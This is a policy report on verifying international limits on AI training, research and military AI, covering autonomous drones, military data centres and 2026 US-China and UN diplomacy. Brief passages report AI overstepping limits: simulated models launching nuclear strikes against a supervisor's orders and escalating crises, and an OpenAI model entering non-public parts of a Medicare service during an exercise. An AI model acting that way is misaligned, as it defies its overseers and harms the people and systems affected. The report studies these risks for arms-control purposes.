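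A third gap arises when a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Suppose a government declares and gets approval for a training run of 10^26 operations. A developer then uses the finished model's answers to train a smaller one with 10^24 operations. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability, although its training run falls far below the limit. An agreement could restrict how much AI-generated text developers may train on, or which models may produce it. Inspectors would need to verify what data went into a model, and the methods for this are not ready.

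Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computation can hold indefinitely, because chips and methods keep improving. They think governments could use verification to monitor the most capable models, understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Research that fits in one server

Some advocates of a halt to superintelligence development also want to restrict research, because better methods would let developers do more with the computation they are allowed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could verify such restrictions but does not settle which research they should cover.

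He cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. A single server can hold that many chips, and he knows of no way to find every such server in the world. But researchers need far more chips to confirm that an idea works at full scale, and many ideas fail at that stage. The number of people who can do the work is also small, perhaps tens of thousands.

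| What the mechanism targets | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, monitored work computers |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code, allowing only approved models |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Securing model weights and research secrets |

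Only five of these 28 mechanisms involve checking what chips do, and two others concern how companies design and make chips. The remaining 21 rely mostly on people and the records they keep, although some, such as code review by AI, also depend on software. Seven of the eight mechanisms against covert projects are forms of reporting, questioning, intelligence or police work, and the eighth is for national leaders to tell their officials to comply. Scher counts the eighth and four others in the catalogue as useful support rather than verification in the usual sense.

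He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. He suggests using the American financial regulator's programme as a model, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Auditors could work full-time on site at declared organisations, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

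The mechanisms aimed at chips still matter when a team wants to expand a secret project. The team might test a new method on a hidden server and then try to use it in a large declared data centre. Inspectors who review the training code there may notice an unpublished method, but they will miss it if the team can use a large hidden data centre instead.

Automation could weaken the methods that depend on people. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of this research by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, leaving fewer people who might defect. He notes that governments could monitor AI systems more intrusively than they could monitor people, but only on chips they know about.

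Another objection is that a government with the power to search homes, run sting operations and monitor researchers' computers could use it against critics or political rivals, a danger Scher acknowledges. Most of the mechanisms also work best when the government wants to find violators, so they are least reliable when it is running the secret project itself, which is the case other states worry about most.

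### How each check leads to another demand

Daley considers a far more modest agreement, using the example of the United States and China. Each would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to limit its runs. The agreement is meant to give each side warning, and Daley thinks both might accept it if neither expected a short lead in AI to become permanent. A joint body would compare records from data centres with lists of chips, and ask for access when something did not match. Both governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what would follow.

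Even under this bargain, the two states could disagree over how much data to share. Suppose Chinese data centres report their chip use hour by hour. American analysts could infer from the pattern how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are, and new AI tools might extract more from the same records years later. China therefore reports only monthly totals. But a monthly total could conceal an undeclared run, so the United States asks to see network records and visit the sites. That would reveal more than the hourly figures did, and China becomes even more cautious. American opponents of the agreement cite every remaining doubt, as opponents of a test ban did, and the American government has to ask for more information.

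Like Vaynman, Daley thinks better monitoring technology can make this worse. He draws this warning from the history of arms control and does not measure the size of the effect, which seems to depend on the method. Under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the owner keeps its data and shows it only inside a secure facility when challenged. But a current probe gives inspectors a continuous record of when each chip is busy, which is the kind of by-product Daley worries about.

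Slower or less detailed evidence may arrive too late. Daley points out that learning about a run after someone has finished the model and copied it gives no warning. A monthly inspection could miss the 29-day run in the earlier example until it was over, whereas Kimpson's probe took three seconds. A treaty meant to provide warning therefore needs something closer to the probe, even though the probe reveals more.

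Daley proposes two remedies. The first, which he calls "filterability", applies Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control to the whole monitoring system, including what it keeps and passes on. Experts would also test in advance how much the system reveals when someone combines its reports with other data. The second remedy is to test doubts about verification before anyone can exploit them politically. Independent teams would try to evade the system under rules agreed beforehand. They would publish how uncertain their results are but keep the most useful evasion methods secret. Any demand for more access would then need tested evidence to support it.

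He does not claim that this would break the cycle. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. Filterability also cannot limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources, and the two governments would still have to trust the experts who judge the secret tests. The governments would also have to decide whether the agreement should cover classified military clusters, which each side would be most reluctant to open.

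Daley wants joint testing to begin before governments commit to negotiating positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks there will not be that much time for AI, so an equivalent group would have to work in short cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises among laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists.

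## Military AI

Even if inspectors could account for every chip in every data centre, they would not know how an army uses the models trained there. An army can copy a finished model onto a small computer inside a weapon, which can change how the weapon behaves without changing how it looks.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an explainer from a Turkish news channel, describes autonomous weapons as systems that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. That person may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses every target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

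Suppose an army has a small attack drone with two modes. In one, the software finds a likely target, radios a picture to an operator and waits for her approval before firing. In the other, it fires without waiting for approval. The modes may differ by a single software setting, with the same airframe, camera, radio and warhead. Inspectors would learn which mode the drone was in when they examined it, but the army could change the setting after they left.

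If the army had 10,000 of these drones and 100 technicians, and each technician needed a minute to update a drone, they could convert the whole fleet in 100 minutes, far less time than it takes to build a missile. Inspectors who came once a month would take about 15 days on average to notice. In the earlier condition for warning time, B would be 100 minutes and D about 15 days, so no response could come in time.

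Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider inspections a weak option for this reason and discuss two remedies. Inspectors could fit each weapon with a device that alerts them to software changes. But an army might install an innocent update on the eve of a war, and its rivals might take the alert as proof of cheating. Engineers could instead build the approval step into hardware that nobody can reprogram. If technicians then needed half an hour to replace a circuit board in each drone, the conversion would still take only 50 hours. But the army would also need 10,000 spare boards, and someone might notice it buying them.

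A state that complied with the limit could also convert its own drones quickly, provided it had already written and tested the software. A cheat's advantage might then last days instead of years, so complying would be less risky. But both armies would already have the forbidden capability, and the agreement would restrain only their use of it.

### Lamberth and Scharre's factors

Lamberth and Scharre think arms control depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but the nuclear powers keep them because they are more useful.

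Autonomous drones may be very useful because they can attack without a radio link. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 80 of an army's 100 drones. If a rule requires approval by radio for every strike, only 20 drones can attack, whereas all 100 could without the rule. An army that followed the rule while its enemy broke it could be at a serious disadvantage.

Whether states can make a limit work depends on four factors:

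- The rule has to be clear. "No AI" would be much vaguer than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. Complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- States have to be able to comply. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. Then, in August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. An unpredictable AI weapon could break an agreement in the same way without anyone ordering it to.
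- States have to be able to verify one another's compliance.
- Few states should need to agree. Two superpowers could settle most Cold War limits between themselves, but many countries can make or buy armed drones.

Lamberth and Scharre find that it has made little difference whether an agreement was legally binding. States mostly keep to agreed limits because they expect others to answer a violation in kind. A study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. When software is hidden, a state may fail to answer a violation it cannot see, or may retaliate for one that never happened.

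States have kept one ban that depends on a weapon's purpose, the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Such lasers probably offered armies little that other weapons did not, so we may not be able to learn much about drones from this example.

### What outsiders could observe

The best outside evidence that a state had broken a ban on autonomous weapons might come from the battlefield. If drones kept hitting moving targets after jammers had cut their radio links, observers might suspect that nobody was approving the strikes. But some drones receive their orders through a long optical fibre, which jamming does not affect, and others may follow a target that the operator approved before the link failed. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an attack. Engineers could examine a captured drone, but only after the war had begun,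 and the drone might have erased its software.

A requirement for human control is even harder to verify, because a person can approve a strike without thinking about it. An operator who approves 300 targets in an hour has an average of 12 seconds for each, and even a perfect record of those approvals could not show how carefully she considered them. Negotiators could set a minimum time per target or a maximum number of targets per operator. Both limits can be measured, but only from records that the army itself keeps.

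Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting the physical weapon, whatever software it runs. States that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, much as the INF Treaty banned missiles of certain ranges regardless of warhead. But armies would then have to give up drones with human pilots as well. Such a ban would also be hard to enforce, because soldiers can attach explosives to a civilian drone in a workshop. Limits on larger platforms are easier to check. Satellites could count uncrewed warships in port, for example, although a cap on ships would not control how each one behaved.

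A geographic limit also avoids the need to inspect software. Two states might agree to keep armed drones 50 kilometres from their border, or armed uncrewed ships out of a particular strait. Radar and satellites could detect many breaches, whichever mode the weapons were in. The limit would provide little warning, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover 50 kilometres in half an hour. It would work much better for ships than for small drones, which an army could hide in a lorry near the border.

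A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions can be narrow or wide. A narrow ban requires a person to decide whether to launch. A wide ban keeps AI out of the whole command system, including the sensors and analysis that tell that person whether an attack is under way. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the state would have complied with the narrow ban but violated the wide one. Lamberth and Scharre think an adversary probably could not observe compliance with such restrictions.

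The wide version may already be difficult for the United States. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy that uses AI to organise and analyse battlefield information for commanders. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications into the same effort.

Two experiments help explain why governments might want such a bar. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear strikes. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, Xu and colleagues found that some simulated runs ended in a nuclear strike launched against a supervisor's orders. Both studies used simulations with models that are now old, so they do not show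 how a current military system would behave.

The narrow version has an advantage over the other rules because most leaders have their own reasons to keep it. A leader who let software start a nuclear war would lose control of the most important decision he could face, whatever his rival did. But a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might want retaliation to be more automatic. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if such a strike killed its leaders, though by most accounts people in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

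### The missing instruments

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI researchers, together with diplomats, must take a leading role in developing arms control tools. They contrast military AI with the two Soviet missiles that inspectors had to tell apart under the INF Treaty, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. Besides the scanner at the factory gate, inspectors had a neutron detector that could distinguish the missiles by the radiation from their warheads. Experts on both sides could test such a measurement against an agreed standard.

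Nobody has an equivalent for AI. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a model's internal calculations to try to work out how it produces its answers. Fujimoto and Benz think the field's methods are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

Better interpretability would solve only part of the problem. An army would have to let inspectors examine its model, which might reveal what the weapon can detect and how to deceive it. The inspectors would also need proof that the model they had examined was the one in the weapons and had not been replaced since. Researchers face similar problems in verifying declared workloads on AI chips, but drones would be harder to track than data centres because they move and an army may lose thousands of them in a month.

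Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for formal limits, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. For now they favour *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

### Rules of conduct, warnings, tests and records

Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents involving uncrewed vessels, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The new agreement might specify how far an armed uncrewed boat must stay from other ships and how it should signal that it is about to use force. Existing agreements set rules for crewed ships and aircraft, and states could extend them to uncrewed ones.

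The crew of a nearby ship can check compliance with a minimum-distance rule themselves by measuring the distance. They do not need to know whether a boat that came too close was following orders or had a software fault, because its owner is responsible for the breach in either case. The rule therefore reduces dangerous encounters between states that know nothing of each other's plans. It offers little protection against a planned surprise attack, since the attacker can keep its distance until it strikes.

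A channel for reporting incidents addresses another kind of uncertainty. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese government network during a test, Chinese officials could see that the intrusion came from the United States but not whether the American government had ordered it. This worry is realistic, since OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

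If the United States told China that an intrusion was an accident, the message would prove little by itself, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same. The message would be more credible if the United States sent it before China noticed the intrusion and included technical details that Chinese engineers could check, because an attacker would rarely want to do either. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which reports to pass on.

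States can share tests for military AI with little trust. If American researchers publish a test that makes models escalate in simulated crises, Chinese researchers can run it on their own models and learn from the results, whatever the Americans intended. Each government has a reason to fix weapons that might act against its orders. But neither government would learn from the exchange whether the other had run the test or acted on the result, and fewer faults might make both armies more willing to use the weapons.

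Drone records could help settle disputes over a particular strike. Each drone might store the picture it took, the target it chose and the operator's approval. Every day the army would send its rival only a hash, or digital fingerprint, of these records. If the rival later questioned a strike, the army could show it only the record of that strike, and the rival could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered the record.

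The hash could not show that the record was true when it was made, because software might have entered the approval itself. An army could also refuse to open a record, either because the strike broke the rules or because the picture would reveal how good its cameras were. Still, a government would have to plan any lie before the strike.

### Military data centres

An agreement to limit AI training would also have to cover, or deliberately exempt, the data centres of armed forces and intelligence agencies. Exempting them would protect the most secrets and might be the easiest option to agree on. But a government could then move a forbidden training run to an exempt site, where 100,000 chips could complete the 10^26 operations in the earlier example in about 29 days. An exemption would also make it harder to search for hidden chips, because a government could claim that any missing ones were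 at a military site. Inspectors would at least have to count the chips entering exempt sites.

Negotiators would also have to define a military site. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, so an army may well run its models in a commercial data centre. If an exemption covered every building used for some military work, a government could claim it for almost any large site.

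Limited inspection would close some of these gaps. Inspectors could count the chips and check that the cables between them were too slow for a large training run, without seeing any code or data. They would not learn what the models were for. The host would still reveal the site's location and power supply, and roughly how much the host's agencies relied on AI, all of which would help an enemy choose targets.

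A cap on the size of exempt sites would let agencies keep their work secret up to a certain amount of computing power. The agreement would also have to limit the number of these sites, because an owner might link them. One site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years for the example run, but 100 such sites would again need only 29 days if they were linked efficiently. Linking them that well is difficult at present.

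Inspectors might check a cap on computing power without entering a site. A site with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about one megawatt, so a sealed meter on the power line could show a red light if the site drew more than that. A continuous reading would be riskier for the host, because a sudden rise might reveal that an agency was preparing an operation. The two sides would also have to make sure the site had no other source of power, and reduce the allowance as chips became more efficient.

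A cap also limits legitimate work. An agency that uses AI to search satellite images and intercepted messages may need far more than 1,000 chips, and its government would press for a higher limit. But a low cap restricts what a hostile government could do at the site, whereas a full exemption relies on that government choosing not to misuse it.

### Diplomacy in 2026

Recent diplomacy has mostly concerned warnings and general principles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese delegation dismissed the danger as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said China naturally views American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

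In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It included no way for either side to check whether the other was complying.

The talks lapsed under Trump, whose administration at first showed little interest, and revived in 2026 after both governments became alarmed that Anthropic's Mythos model could break into computer systems. In September the two governments agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. EconoTimes reports that Washington expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but that China's public summary did not list those subjects.

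In a speech in New York on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected America and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

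Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This wording leaves a lot open, since one drone strike would probably not count as a major operation, and a general who ordered 1,000 autonomous drones into the air would arguably be the human involved. China's version is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions.

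Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that nobody gave details of what they would contain or how they would apply. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work. None of these announcements included inspections, data exchanges or any other means of verification.

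The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, then proposed talks on a binding agreement at the convention's review conference in November, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

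The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate". Government experts now have two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

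If Lamberth and Scharre are right about legal status, whether rules are binding may matter less than whether states can detect violations. The conference created no new restrictions, so there is nothing to verify yet. The experts could still include some form of verification in the instrument, but the convention's existing protocols rely mainly on consultations and states' own reports.
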